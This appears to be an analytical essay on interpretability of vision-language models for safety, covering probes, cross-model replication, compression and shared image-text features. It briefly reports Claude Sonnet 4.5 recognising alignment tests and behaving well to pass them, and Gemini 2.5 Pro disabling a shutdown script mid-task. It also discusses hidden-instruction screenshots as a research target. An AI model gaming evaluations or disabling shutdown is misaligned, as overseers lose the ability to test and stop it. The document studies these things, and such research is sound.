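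However, a probe can give different results on activations that are very similar. Suppose a probe for dangerous requests reads two numbers, multiplies them by 2 and −1, adds the results, and raises an alarm above 3. A typed request for a poison recipe produces the activations 3 and 1, which score 5 and raise the alarm. A photograph of the same request in handwriting produces 2 and 1.5, which score 2.5 and do not. The cosine similarity of the two activation vectors is 0.95, so a researcher who measured only similarity would have expected the probe to work on the photograph.

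How much this failure of the first premise matters depends on how the harmless photographs score. If they score about 0.5, the company can lower the threshold for images to 1.5, which takes a set of labelled pictures and perhaps a day's work. If many of them also score 2.5, no threshold will separate the two groups, and someone has to find out what happens to images inside the model, which calls for a research programme.

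The argument is also weaker for architectures like Chameleon's, in which Serra and colleagues found that image and text vectors hardly resembled each other. The third premise leaves out errors made earlier, in the vision encoder. If an altered picture makes the encoder register a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the language model receives an ordinary representation of a speed limit sign, and a text tool has nothing unusual to detect.

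### Google DeepMind changes course

The complaint that interpretability had not proved useful has gained some support from within the field since 2024. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, worked with Joseph on the 2024 post. The team now picks a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, looks for a proxy task that it can measure on current models and expects to track the real goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

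The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose existing alignment tests had stopped finding any misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic subtracted a steering vector associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for simple methods, because steering had worked better than more complex ones. The team acknowledges that subtracting the vector could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, if the vector contained something related to misalignment, but doubts that this happened.

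SAEs were among the methods that did no better than steering. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how accurate a reconstruction had to be for any practical purpose. The researchers learned more from testing the prediction that probes built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, which turned out to be mostly false. SAEs did help people discover things they had not been looking for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team recommends building a dataset of examples instead when a researcher can already describe what they are looking for. It cut back its work on SAEs because they did not seem useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

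Sometimes the team didn't need activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

Much of this counts against vision research as people usually practise it. The team does not consider toy models, or tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, useful settings by default, because a finding may be a quirk of the model. It expects projects that use them to make a stronger case for what goal they serve. LLaVA-1.5 is much larger than GPT-2 Small but still far from the frontier, so the same standard should probably apply. Locating a cat would not meet that standard, but testing whether a method can find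 an instruction hidden in a screenshot might.

Other parts of the team's position are more favourable to vision work. The team argues that research on models far from future systems contributes mainly by showing which methods work, and this is the purpose of using images as a testbed. It also favours settings that few people have explored, since they offer more easy discoveries, and image interpretability is still less explored than language interpretability.

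One reader of the post objected to the change, arguing that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, and asked what would have become of Newton or Darwin if they had pursued only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity but suspects that too many already do. Curiosity and unforeseen uses are legitimate grounds for defending vision work, but they apply equally well to any other basic research.

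### An assumption that few have tested

In their survey, Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption they call "largely untested". They don't say it is false, but their observation carries some weight because many of the survey's contributors work on interpretability themselves.

Some AI agents investigate other models by writing prompts and studying the answers. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that giving such agents current mechanistic tools brought no clear improvement. They still expect analysis of a model's internals to remain necessary in the near term, because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. They add that better training may eventually make some of those failures rare, which would reduce the need for this analysis.

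Even small networks have been hard to explain completely. In 2023, researchers explained how a network learns group operations, the abstract rules for combining things such as rotations. The next year, others argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third group showed that both were incomplete, even though the task has an exact mathematical definition. A complete explanation of how a VLM answers questions about a street scene must be a long way off, and a project that depends on one has probably started too early.

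This objection applies less to partial explanations. For example, researchers made a model's answers more accurate by removing attention heads that copy false numbers, without needing to understand the rest of the model.

### Whether working probes answer the objection

Some companies now run probes on their commercial systems to catch misuse. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, which he considers simple and boring but effective. This looks like the practical success that the commenter could not find in 2024.

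The commenter had anticipated this reply, however. They thought that work described as "interpretability" was often more useful than existing methods, but that work described as "mechanistic interpretability" basically never was. Whether a probe is a counterexample to their view therefore depends on whether it counts as mechanistic.

Barez and colleagues call a method mechanistic only if it works with the model's internals and tests causes by intervening on them. An ordinary probe meets only the first condition. The DeepMind team distinguishes using a model's internals from trying to understand the model, and considers the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 an example of only the first. The table applies these distinctions to four pieces of work.

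| Work | Result | Uses internals | Seeks to explain the model | Tests causes inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for misuse | Flag requests to commercial systems | Yes | No | No |
| Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Exposed misbehaviour that tests had missed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reading Gemini's reasoning | Explained why it avoided shutdown | No | Yes | No |
| Removing heads from small VLMs | Made false answers less common | Yes | Yes | Yes |

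If mechanistic interpretability only requires intervening on internals, the steering result is a useful example on a frontier system, and "basically never" is out of date. If it must also explain a mechanism, only the last row qualifies, and nobody has shown that removing those heads helps with a frontier system. The commenter seems to have meant something closer to the second definition, so the probes do not really answer the objection.

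The objection that vision work is premature applies to projects whose methods have not yet succeeded on text. A researcher who wants to trace how LLaVA combines shape and colour, for example, still has to explain why this is worth doing before similar work on text has succeeded. Training a probe to detect malicious instructions in screenshots isn't premature, because probes already work on text, but it could be redundant if a probe trained on text might detect the same instructions.

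### What the researcher would do instead

Useful work can still be a poor choice if it displaces something better. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone planning a large investment in mechanistic interpretability first estimate how much the same resources would improve safety if spent elsewhere. One of its methods, training cross-layer transcoders (relatives of SAEs that connect several layers), can take thousands of GPU hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. Safeguards that check a model's behaviour may reduce risk sooner.

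How much safety work is lost when someone studies LLaVA depends on what they would otherwise do. The loss is large for an engineer who would otherwise build safeguards for a company's agents, but very small for a computer-vision researcher who would otherwise work on more accurate image classifiers. The DeepMind team's advice to choose important problems by comparative advantage allows for this difference.

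It also matters how many people already work on each problem. Suppose 190 researchers study text and 10 study images, and the benefit from each area is its importance multiplied by the logarithm of the number of researchers. One more researcher then adds roughly

importance / number of researchers

Even if text is ten times as important as images, the next researcher does more good by working on images, where she adds 1/10, or 0.1, than on text, where she adds 10/190, or about 0.05.

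Redundancy can reverse this. If text tools would provide 80 per cent of the benefit on images anyway, the importance of separate vision work falls to 0.2, and the next vision researcher adds only 0.02. The two options are equal when text tools provide about 47 per cent of the benefit. These numbers are invented, and returns may not be logarithmic, but the comparison clearly depends on how much of the vision work is redundant.

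The objection that vision work is premature applies to text as well. If nobody knows whether mechanistic interpretability will ever be useful, the expected value of studying text and images falls, but their ranking stays the same if both fall by the same proportion. That uncertainty is a reason to leave interpretability for something like behavioural safeguards. It favours text over images only if researchers are more likely to achieve the first clear success on text, which may well be true because the tools for text are better.

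Those tools took time to build, which is a reason not to wait. Joseph and colleagues blame slow progress on vision partly on a lack of accessible software and pretrained weights. If everyone had waited for interpretability to succeed on text, work on these would have started only when companies already needed them. Prisma now provides some of them, so the next project on images should take less work than the first. In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph goes further and says she is pessimistic about prioritizing research on language models over other kinds of input. She notes that this was also the philosophy at Meta's AI laboratory, where she expected many of her readers to be.

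A field can keep a few people on images without going that far. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence in a system's safety, and the original commenter also accepted diversification. The least controversial job for those few people is to test whether methods that work on text also work on images, as the commenter asked. Rudman describes one obstacle that such attempts have already exposed, a shortage of good ways to corrupt images for causal experiments.

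Many of these checks could be done in two weeks, which is how long the DeepMind team likes to allow before it expects signs of progress. A company could take 500 malicious requests that its text probe catches, turn them into screenshots, and count how many the probe still catches. It could also run the probe on harmless screenshots to check for false alarms. If the probe catches 490 of the malicious screenshots, the company has little reason to train a separate probe for such images. A count of 300 would give vision researchers a proxy task and the company a reason to fund their work.

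## How far findings have held from one open model to another

Researchers who took up that proxy task would probably start with one open VLM, and the company would want to know whether their answer held for its own system. Outsiders can't check that, but they can check whether a finding on one open model holds on another. A finding that didn't would suggest that it might not hold for the company's system either, since open models differ from one another in many of the ways that frontier systems presumably do. Because open models also share many parts, a finding that held on both would be less conclusive evidence about the company's system.

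### What counts as a replication

Suppose a study of one VLM reports that a probe in the middle layers can tell when a picture shows a gun. The model stops refusing dangerous requests when the researchers overwrite the tokens that cover the gun, and an alarm based on the probe catches nearly all such requests. A second team repeats the study on another model. It might succeed at four levels:

- Method: the team can run the same procedure on the second model and get scores.
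- Information: the probe detects guns about as well as it did in the first model.
- Cause: overwriting the tokens that cover the gun stops the refusals there too.
- Safety: the alarm again catches nearly all dangerous requests, with few false alarms.

A finding that holds at one level may not hold at the next. A probe may detect guns from a model's activations even though the model's refusals depend only on the wording of the request. The alarm might still work on the second model even if the causal result fails there.

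It is not always clear what counts as the same cause in two different models. The fifth head in layer 12 of one model, for example, has no natural counterpart in a model with a different number of heads and layers. Causal replications therefore tend to compare things that every VLM has, such as image tokens and the words of the question, and they provide less evidence about individual heads.

### Reading visual tokens with captions

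*LatentLens* tests whether people can interpret visual tokens in many models. The researchers ran nearly three million photo captions through each language model and stored the vectors for the words at eight layers. To read a visual token, they looked for the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it. For a patch of a building, one of the closest was "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories, so the word clearly means floors.

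GPT-5 then judged the five closest words. It counted a token as interpretable if at least one word described something visible in the token's region of the image, was conceptually related to that region, or described something elsewhere in the image. This standard is generous because a token for a patch of floor can pass by matching "cat" if there is a cat on the bed. GPT-5 agreed fairly well with human judges on 1,020 cases (a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

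The researchers first built nine models by connecting three image encoders to three language models and training only the adapter. In almost all of them, between 60 and 85 per cent of visual tokens were interpretable at every layer tested. This was true even with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text.

The researchers then tested six existing VLMs, and the results varied much more. On average across layers, 86 per cent of tokens were interpretable in Molmo-7B-D and 78 per cent in Molmo-72B. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B reached 55 to 62 per cent, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B reached only 33 to 35 per cent. The researchers say that larger models show less consistent trends across layers, and they leave the reason to future work.

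The comparison doesn't show whether visual tokens get harder to read as models grow, because the models differ in more than size. Molmo-72B is the largest of the six but has the second-highest score. The two Qwen models belong to different generations. LLaVA-NeXT-34B uses a different language model from LLaVA-1.5-7B and cuts large images into tiles, so each token covers a smaller area, and a token that covers only a few hairs of a cat may not match anything in particular.

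The method may also suit some models better than others. The researchers stored caption vectors at layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and at two layers near the end. If they used the same list for a model with 60 layers, they had no caption vectors to compare with between layers 24 and 58. This gap can't be the whole explanation either, because Molmo-72B has even more layers.

The drop therefore shows that a method that can read most of LLaVA-1.5's tokens can fail on most of another model's. It does not show that the larger models hold less information about the picture or use it less. The researchers note that they have not studied whether what the method finds affects a model's behaviour.

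One of the older methods, which compares visual tokens with the vectors for single words at the language model's input, did unusually well on Molmo-72B. With it, 70 per cent of the tokens were interpretable, compared with the 11 to 35 per cent typical of the older methods on these six models. The paper attributes the exception to Molmo-72B's use of an OLMo language model. However, that version of Molmo appears to be based on Qwen2. If it is, the result has no good explanation yet, because fewer than 20 per cent of tokens were interpretable when the same method was used with Qwen2 in the nine purpose-built models.

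*LatentLens* replicated its method in all six models, though the amount of readable information varied between them by a factor of more than two. In all six, visual tokens at the language model's input also resembled text vectors from its middle layers more than they resembled the vectors for words at the input.

### Three correlations and one causal test

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied pictures that contradict what a model would predict, such as an ostrich with three legs. They paired 197 normal pictures with edited versions and asked the same question about both pictures in each pair. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones.

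They trained a probe at each layer to read the count from the final position of the prompt. For each pair, they measured how far the edit moved the probe towards the new count and how far it moved the model's output:

u = probe margin on edited picture − probe margin on normal picture

M = output margin on edited picture − output margin on normal picture

A margin is the score for the new count minus the score for the usual one. Suppose giving the ostrich a third leg moves the probe's margin from −4 to +1 and the output's margin from −6 to −5.5. Then u, the change in the probe's margin, is 5, and M, the change in the output's margin, is 0.5. The layer's activations reflect the third leg, but the answer hardly changes. If pairs with a larger u also tend to have a larger M, the layer is coupled to the output.

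The coupling was weak and variable in the early and middle layers of all three models tested. At the last layer, it reached about 0.81 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.78 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.82 in LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, on a scale similar to that of a correlation.

The close agreement between these three numbers is weak evidence of replication, because one would expect high values in almost any model. The model computes its answer from the final position's activation at the last layer, so a good probe of that activation will move with the answer. The point where strong coupling begins is more informative, and it differed between models. It was 71 per cent of the way through the layers in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 59 per cent in the larger Qwen model and 77 per cent in LLaVA.

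Zhou and colleagues ran causal tests only on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They copied the final position's activation from the edited run into the normal run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the output moved towards the new count. Copying at the input to layer 27 moved it by 0.067 on average, and copying just after that layer's attention step moved it by 0.227. Copying at the last layer moved it by 0.301, the average difference between the two runs. Layer 27's attention step therefore raises the share of the effect present at the final position from about 22 to 75 per cent.

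The correlations in the other two models do not test this specific claim about a mechanism, because they would look much the same if four attention steps each delivered part of the count. The layer number can't carry over, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B has only 28 layers. The same relative depth would be around layer 21, but nobody has reported whether anything special happens there. An engineer who wanted to make the larger model respond to the third leg would have to search for the right place from the beginning.

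All three models show this failure. When the researchers blurred pictures in seven steps until no outlines were visible, an average of between 29 and 48 per cent of answers across twelve benchmarks never changed. But the experiments with false prompts showed that models can fail in the same way for different reasons.

### Two routes from the picture to the answer

In the best causal replication so far, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Salazar, Frank and colleagues investigated why earlier studies had disagreed. Neo and colleagues had found that LLaVA's final position takes information about an object directly from the image tokens, while Zhang and colleagues had found that the words of the question always collect it first.

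Salazar and colleagues ran a model on one picture but replaced the question tokens' activations, at every layer, with those from a run on a different picture. The image tokens then pointed to one answer and the question tokens to another, so the model's answer showed which it relied on. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the question tokens in three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

| Task | Pictures | 4B | 8B | 32B |
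|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | Drawn shapes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Naming an object | Natural images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Position of one object relative to another | Drawn shapes | 98 | 80 | 100 |
| Position of one object relative to another | Natural images | 91 | 99 | 99 |
| Position of an object in the picture | Drawn shapes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position of an object in the picture | Natural images | 90 | 85 | 94 |

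The model has both routes, and the task largely determines which one it uses. The pattern hardly changed in a version of the model eight times larger. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern, and so did LLaVA-1.5-7B, except that LLaVA used the question tokens to locate objects even among drawn shapes.

The earlier studies relied on blocking attention, which can make a model route information differently than it normally does. When Salazar and colleagues stopped Qwen3-VL-4B's final position from attending to the image, the model named objects as well as before, even though it normally uses that connection to name them. Blocking shows which connections a model can do without, and two models may differ in that even if they normally work the same way.

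Something similar seems to happen in LLaVA. The researchers also stopped the question tokens from attending to the image. Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B still named every drawn shape correctly, but LLaVA's accuracy fell from 100 to 24.5 per cent, the same as its score with no picture. This is hard to reconcile with the patching result, which suggested that LLaVA names objects by the direct route. At the very least, LLaVA needs more than the direct route, unlike the other two models.

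Results can also depend on the prompt. When the prompt listed the possible answers, Qwen3-VL-4B began to send information about the object through the question tokens. Rewording the question without changing the task did not have this effect. Two teams could therefore get different results on the same model just because one of them asked a multiple-choice question.

The causal effects replicate, but only for large groups of tokens. Salazar and colleagues did not identify the attention heads that carry the information along either route, and they excluded pictures for which a model gave a wrong answer.

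### Larger models

Other causal effects do change with size. *DeepStack* is a design that feeds image features into the language model at its input and again at deeper layers, and Qwen3-VL uses a version of it. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests what the features added at deeper layers contribute by feeding in one picture at the input and another at the deeper layers, with one object coloured differently. With photographs, the original DeepStack model followed the picture at the deeper layers, while Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B followed the one at the input.

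In another test, the researchers blurred the picture at every entry, which lowered both Qwen models' accuracy on the direction of stripes by 50 percentage points. When they restored the clear picture at only the later entries, the 32-billion-parameter model regained 48 points and the 8-billion one only 8. Someone who had studied only the smaller model would have thought the later entries nearly useless for correcting errors. This result is compatible with the stable pattern that Salazar and colleagues found in the same family, because a larger model can normally use the same route as a smaller one and still be much better at using an alternative.

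Nooralahzadeh and colleagues seem to have published the only causal test on an open VLM above 70 billion parameters. They ran a patching experiment on several models, including Qwen2-VL-72B, using 100 pictures of wrongly coloured objects per model. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying only the image tokens had 70 per cent of the effect of copying every token. In the 72-billion version it had the full effect, as it did in the larger versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2. Image tokens were therefore at least as important in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

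They also write that the true colour overtakes the false one earlier in larger models. The score for "blue" passed the score for "yellow" 71 per cent of the way through Qwen2-VL-7B and 57 per cent of the way through the 72-billion-parameter version. The change also came earlier in the larger InternVL2 model, but in LLaVA-1.5 it came later, at 52 per cent in the larger model and 42 per cent in the smaller. The trend held in two of the three model families, and the evidence for it comes from the logit lens rather than an intervention. The only models in which they tried to correct the errors by steering had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

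Studies of the same behaviour are not always comparable. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) also examines conflicts between a picture and what a model expects, but it keeps the picture fixed and changes whether the prompt asks for what the model sees or what is usual. It then patches only the final position. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that patching this position did almost nothing, but their two runs used different pictures with the same instruction, so neither result confirms or refutes the other.

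### Mixture-of-experts models

There is causal work on mixture-of-experts VLMs, though apparently not on the largest open ones. *VisMMOE* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, image tokens spread over many experts while text tokens concentrate on fewer. Some experts handle almost only image tokens, and an observer would naturally take them for the model's vision specialists.

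*Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) tests this by switching experts off. In one example, Qwen3-VL still gave the right answer with high confidence without its 727 vision-only experts, but got it wrong without 424 experts that handle both images and text. Similarly, switching off every routed expert in Kimi-VL lowered its accuracy by 2.0 percentage points at the image positions, compared with 37.2 at the text positions. Gemma-4, by contrast, depended on experts at the image positions, although switching off its vision-only experts changed accuracy by no more than 1 point.

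All three models needed experts at the image positions to read text in pictures. In Kimi-VL, switching these experts off lowered the score on TextVQA, which tests this ability, by 17 points. A researcher who tested Kimi-VL only on photographs of objects would have concluded that they hardly matter, and would have been wrong about screenshots full of text. So a finding that holds in another model may still not hold on another task.

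### The same model after compression

A developer may also change a model after someone has studied it. Two ways to save memory are pruning, which removes some of the weights, and quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied each method to the image encoder and adapter of LLaVA-1.5-7B and of BLIP-VQA, an older and smaller VLM. Pruning removed half of the weights, and quantisation stored each weight in 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values.

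They used a form of patching to rank the parts of each model by importance for questions about colour and size. They then measured the overlap between the top 25 before and after compression by dividing the number of parts on both lists by the number on at least one. If 22 parts stay on the list, the overlap is 22/28, or about 0.79.

They also trained a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for two models and gives each feature a direction in each model. This shows how many features the original and compressed models share, and whether the shared features still have the same direction.

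| Model | Change | Overlap of top 25 parts | Share of features in both | Average similarity of shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Quantised | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pruned | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| BLIP-VQA | Quantised | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| BLIP-VQA | Pruned | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The most important parts of the circuits mostly stay the same under both pruning and quantisation. Elluru and colleagues conclude that quantisation changes the circuits more than pruning does, partly because it reshuffles the 25 least important parts. This reshuffling matters less, since even a small disturbance can reorder parts that hardly affect the answer. They also found that quantisation changed the order of the 25 most important parts more than pruning did.

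The last column matters more for reusing a probe or a steering vector. In the pruned BLIP-VQA, nearly all features still exist, but their directions are almost at right angles to the old ones. A steering vector from the original model would push the pruned one in a largely unrelated direction, even though a study of which parts of the model are important would find little change.

The feature results warrant caution. The researchers trained each crosscoder on about 470 examples, very few for thousands of features, and many features never activated. In LLaVA, they also read the features from a vector summarising the whole image that LLaVA does not pass to its language model.

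Even without compression, a finding may depend on chance events in training. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) addresses this by repeating an experiment in Qwen3-VL-2B that uses an invented noun, "wug". The researchers trained four more pairs of vectors for the singular and plural. The results were mostly consistent, but on one patching measure the effect was weaker with pictures than with text.

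Elluru and colleagues also tested refusals, using LLaVA-1.6-13B and 420 harmful inputs, each matched with a harmless one. The original model coherently refused 39.0 per cent of the harmful inputs, compared with 33.9 per cent after 4-bit quantisation and 22.0 per cent after pruning half of the weights. The pruned model answered another 22.0 per cent incoherently, and it complied slightly less often than before pruning.

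Patching had identified 30 parts of this model as critical for refusal, but that result failed a causal check on the same model. Pruning half of the weights in those parts left 32.5 per cent coherent refusals, almost the same as the 32.6 per cent left after pruning the same number of random parts. The adapter had ranked first, yet the model refused more often (35.8 per cent) when the researchers pruned only the adapter. The adapter may have ranked first because everything the language model learns about a picture comes through it, so copying its output replaces the whole picture.

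The study also doesn't connect its work on circuits and features to its work on refusals. It compared circuits and features in LLaVA-1.5-7B and BLIP-VQA on questions about colour and size, but tested refusals in a different model. Rotated features may have weakened the refusals, though nobody has shown this.

### The levels that studies have reached

The table gives the highest level at which each study's findings held across models or across versions of one model. It includes the earlier experiment on heads that copy a false number from the prompt.

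| Study | Models and sizes | Level reached | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LatentLens* | Six existing VLMs, 7B to 72B | Information | Low scores in two models of 32B and 34B |
| Zhou and colleagues | Three, 3B to 7B | Information | Causal tests in the 3B model only |
| Heads that copy false numbers | Three, all 7B | Cause, for individual heads | Two of the three share a language model |
| Salazar and colleagues | Five, 4B to 32B | Cause, for groups of tokens | LLaVA differs in part |
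| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Nine, 7B to 72B | Cause, for groups of tokens | Steering tested only at 7B to 8B |
| *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* | Four, including Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B | Cause, in part | Later entries matter far more in the 32B model |
| *Lit Up but Not Needed* | Three mixture-of-experts models | Cause, for groups of experts | Gemma-4 differs in part |
| Elluru and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B and BLIP-VQA, before and after compression | Cause, for parts of the encoder and adapter | Refusals tested in one other model |

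Causal findings have held up better across models than sceptics might have expected, given how little agreement Usama and Chang found in the late layers of text models. But the findings that held are mostly coarse. Knowing that the image tokens determine which colour a model reports is useful, but it is much less specific than knowing which attention heads to monitor. The models are also less independent than their number suggests, since three of the five that Salazar and colleagues studied are different sizes of Qwen3-VL.

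None of these studies developed a safeguard on one model and then tested it unchanged on another, so none showed whether a safeguard transfers between models. Some research is moving toward safety applications. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) copies activations between safe and unsafe versions of an input, in both directions and at four strengths, to trace what makes a VLM judge the input unsafe. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) proposes using the router's scores in mixture-of-experts VLMs for safety.

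### An experiment that would settle the question

A convincing test would require researchers to write down their predictions before they look inside another model. They could study VLMs that obey malicious instructions hidden in screenshots. They would use five small models to work out which tokens carry the instruction when a model obeys it, how deep in the network this happens, and how to train a probe that detects it.

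The researchers would then make predictions for eight models they had not studied: two larger versions of the small ones, two from other families with more than 70 billion parameters, two with mixture-of-experts layers, and two trained on images from the start. They might predict that copying in the image tokens from a clean screenshot, 60 per cent of the way through the layers, would prevent at least half of the cases in which the model obeys a malicious one, and that copying in the same number of random tokens would prevent fewer than 5 per cent. They might also predict that an alarm would catch 90 per cent of the malicious screenshots while going off on 1 per cent of harmless ones. They would retrain the probe for each model but fix the training method in advance.

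Researchers testing whether findings hold across models would need to patch activations as well as block attention, because a model might switch to another route when they block one. They should also ask a second group to make predictions from the models' published designs and behaviour alone. If that group did equally well, the internal work on small models would have added nothing to the predictions.

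If each prediction had an even chance of coming true by luck, at least seven of the eight would come true about 3.5 per cent of the time. Two failures in the models trained on images from the start would suggest that the difference in design was the cause, while failures in the largest models would suggest that small models are a poor guide to large ones, whatever their design.

The open-model part should take little compute. Salazar and colleagues needed only a few GPU-days for all their experiments, although the models above 70 billion parameters would need more. A company would then have to run the same tests on its frontier system and publish which predictions came true. It could do this without releasing any weights. If the predictions held on all eight open models but failed on the frontier system, the company's private training would be a likely reason, and small open models would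 be a poor place to study hidden instructions until someone had reproduced that training.

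## Whether images and text share the internal representations that matter for safety

The redundancy argument depends on a model using the same representations for dangers shown in images and dangers described in text. But images and text can share representations to varying degrees. A picture and a sentence might activate the same feature through different parts of the network, and a model might detect the same danger in both but refuse only one of the requests.

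### Text features that respond to pictures

The most direct evidence from a commercial model comes from Anthropic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using at the time. The SAEs learned from text alone, but a feature that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages also activated on pictures of it. Features for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure responded to relevant pictures too.

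Two of the features are more directly relevant to safety. One that activates on security flaws in code also activated on pictures of people bypassing security measures. The other, which activates on software backdoors, also activated on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Such pictures need not contain any code, so these features seem to represent something fairly abstract.

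The claim about images rests on very few examples. In the main text, the researchers describe how nine features respond to pictures, out of roughly 15 million features that were ever active, and illustrate these responses with a handful of pictures. For text, they had another model rate about 1,000 examples for each of four features. They describe no such test for images, and they don't report in the main text how many features failed to respond to the expected pictures.

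They also had trouble measuring, even for text, how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. A monitor depends on that reliability. If the backdoor feature activated on only 30 of 100 photographs of hidden cameras, the published examples could all come from those 30, and a monitor that used the feature would miss the other 70.

Some features activated strongly on many pictures regardless of what they showed. To find the features specific to a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers discarded those that also activated on a picture of Taylor Swift. The feature for the bridge then ranked first, followed by two for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails. This is good evidence that a picture's content can activate features learned from text. But the discarded features suggest that image input also changes the activations regardless of what the image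 shows, which could mislead a probe.

Templeton and colleagues consider the result a reason for optimism because images are so unlike the SAEs' training data, but they call it very preliminary. They also say they have not shown any of their features to be useful for safety.

### Pictures written as text

An Anthropic note from October 2025 describes similar work on newer models, but with pictures written as text. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) reports features in models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to the same thing in prose, in ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters) and in SVG code, which draws a picture from written instructions such as "circle" and "path". One feature activated on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the @ signs used as eyes in an ASCII face, and on the lines of code that drew the eyes in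 an SVG face. The researchers had removed all comments and labels that might have identified the drawing.

The feature depended on context. An @ sign alone did not activate it, but one that followed the outline of a head did. In a human-drawn SVG of a dog, no nose feature activated until the researchers moved the code for the nose after the code for the eyes.

Steering experiments also provide some causal evidence. When the researchers steered the base version of Sonnet 4.5 against a "say smile" feature, it drew a frowning face instead of a smiling one. Steering towards a "say cat" feature added ears and whiskers. They had found these features by looking at activations on ordinary sentences, so features identified in prose can control a drawing.

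However, the model received all of these pictures as characters and code, without a vision encoder or adapter. Reading them also differs from seeing a photograph because order matters. A language model cannot use the eyes to interpret a nose that comes before them in the code, whereas every patch in LLaVA's vision encoder can draw on every other. The note therefore doesn't test the step where the redundancy argument is most likely to fail, which is converting pixels into something the language model can use. Tarng and colleagues also worked mostly with faces and animals, and Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

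### How deep in the network images start to resemble text

Open models allow a more systematic test. Venhoff and colleagues trained only the adapter between CLIP and Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google language model, so SAEs that others had already trained on Gemma's text activations remained valid. These SAEs were available for every layer, so the team could see at which layer the representations of visual tokens begin to resemble those of text.

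They measured how accurately the text SAEs could reconstruct the visual tokens and how many features this took. As a third measure, they gave GPT-4o the descriptions of the three features that each picture activated most strongly, and asked whether any closely matched something in the picture. For comparison, they ran the language model on written versions of the same information. The text SAEs described the visual tokens poorly until around layer 18 of 26, where all three measures levelled off.

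A text probe that reads layer 8 of such a model would therefore receive image activations unlike any in its training data. The same probe trained at layer 20 would be more likely to work on images. A company could test this easily by training the same probe at several depths.

The late convergence may partly result from comparing visual tokens at each layer with text at the same layer. *LatentLens* found that visual tokens at the language model's input already resemble text from its middle layers. An SAE trained on layer 2 would reconstruct such tokens badly, even if one trained on layer 12 would reconstruct them well.

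The third measure is also lenient, since a picture passes if one of three features matches something in it. The model was a fairly weak VLM. It answered 39.6 per cent of questions correctly on GQA, a test of reasoning about pictures, compared with 62.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In most VLMs, the language model is also trained on images, which could make images resemble text sooner or give the model separate features for them. Venhoff and colleagues leave these models to future work.

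### The same task with different components

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) examined computation rather than features. It tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In the counting task, for example, the models had to say how many bananas were in a written list or in a picture. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

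For each version, they estimated how much every attention head and every neuron in the feed-forward steps contributed to the answer. They then looked for the smallest set of components that preserved more than 80 per cent of the model's performance, and called this set the circuit. To compare the circuits for text and images, they took the share of all their components that the two had in common. Large circuits overlap more by chance, so they corrected the result:

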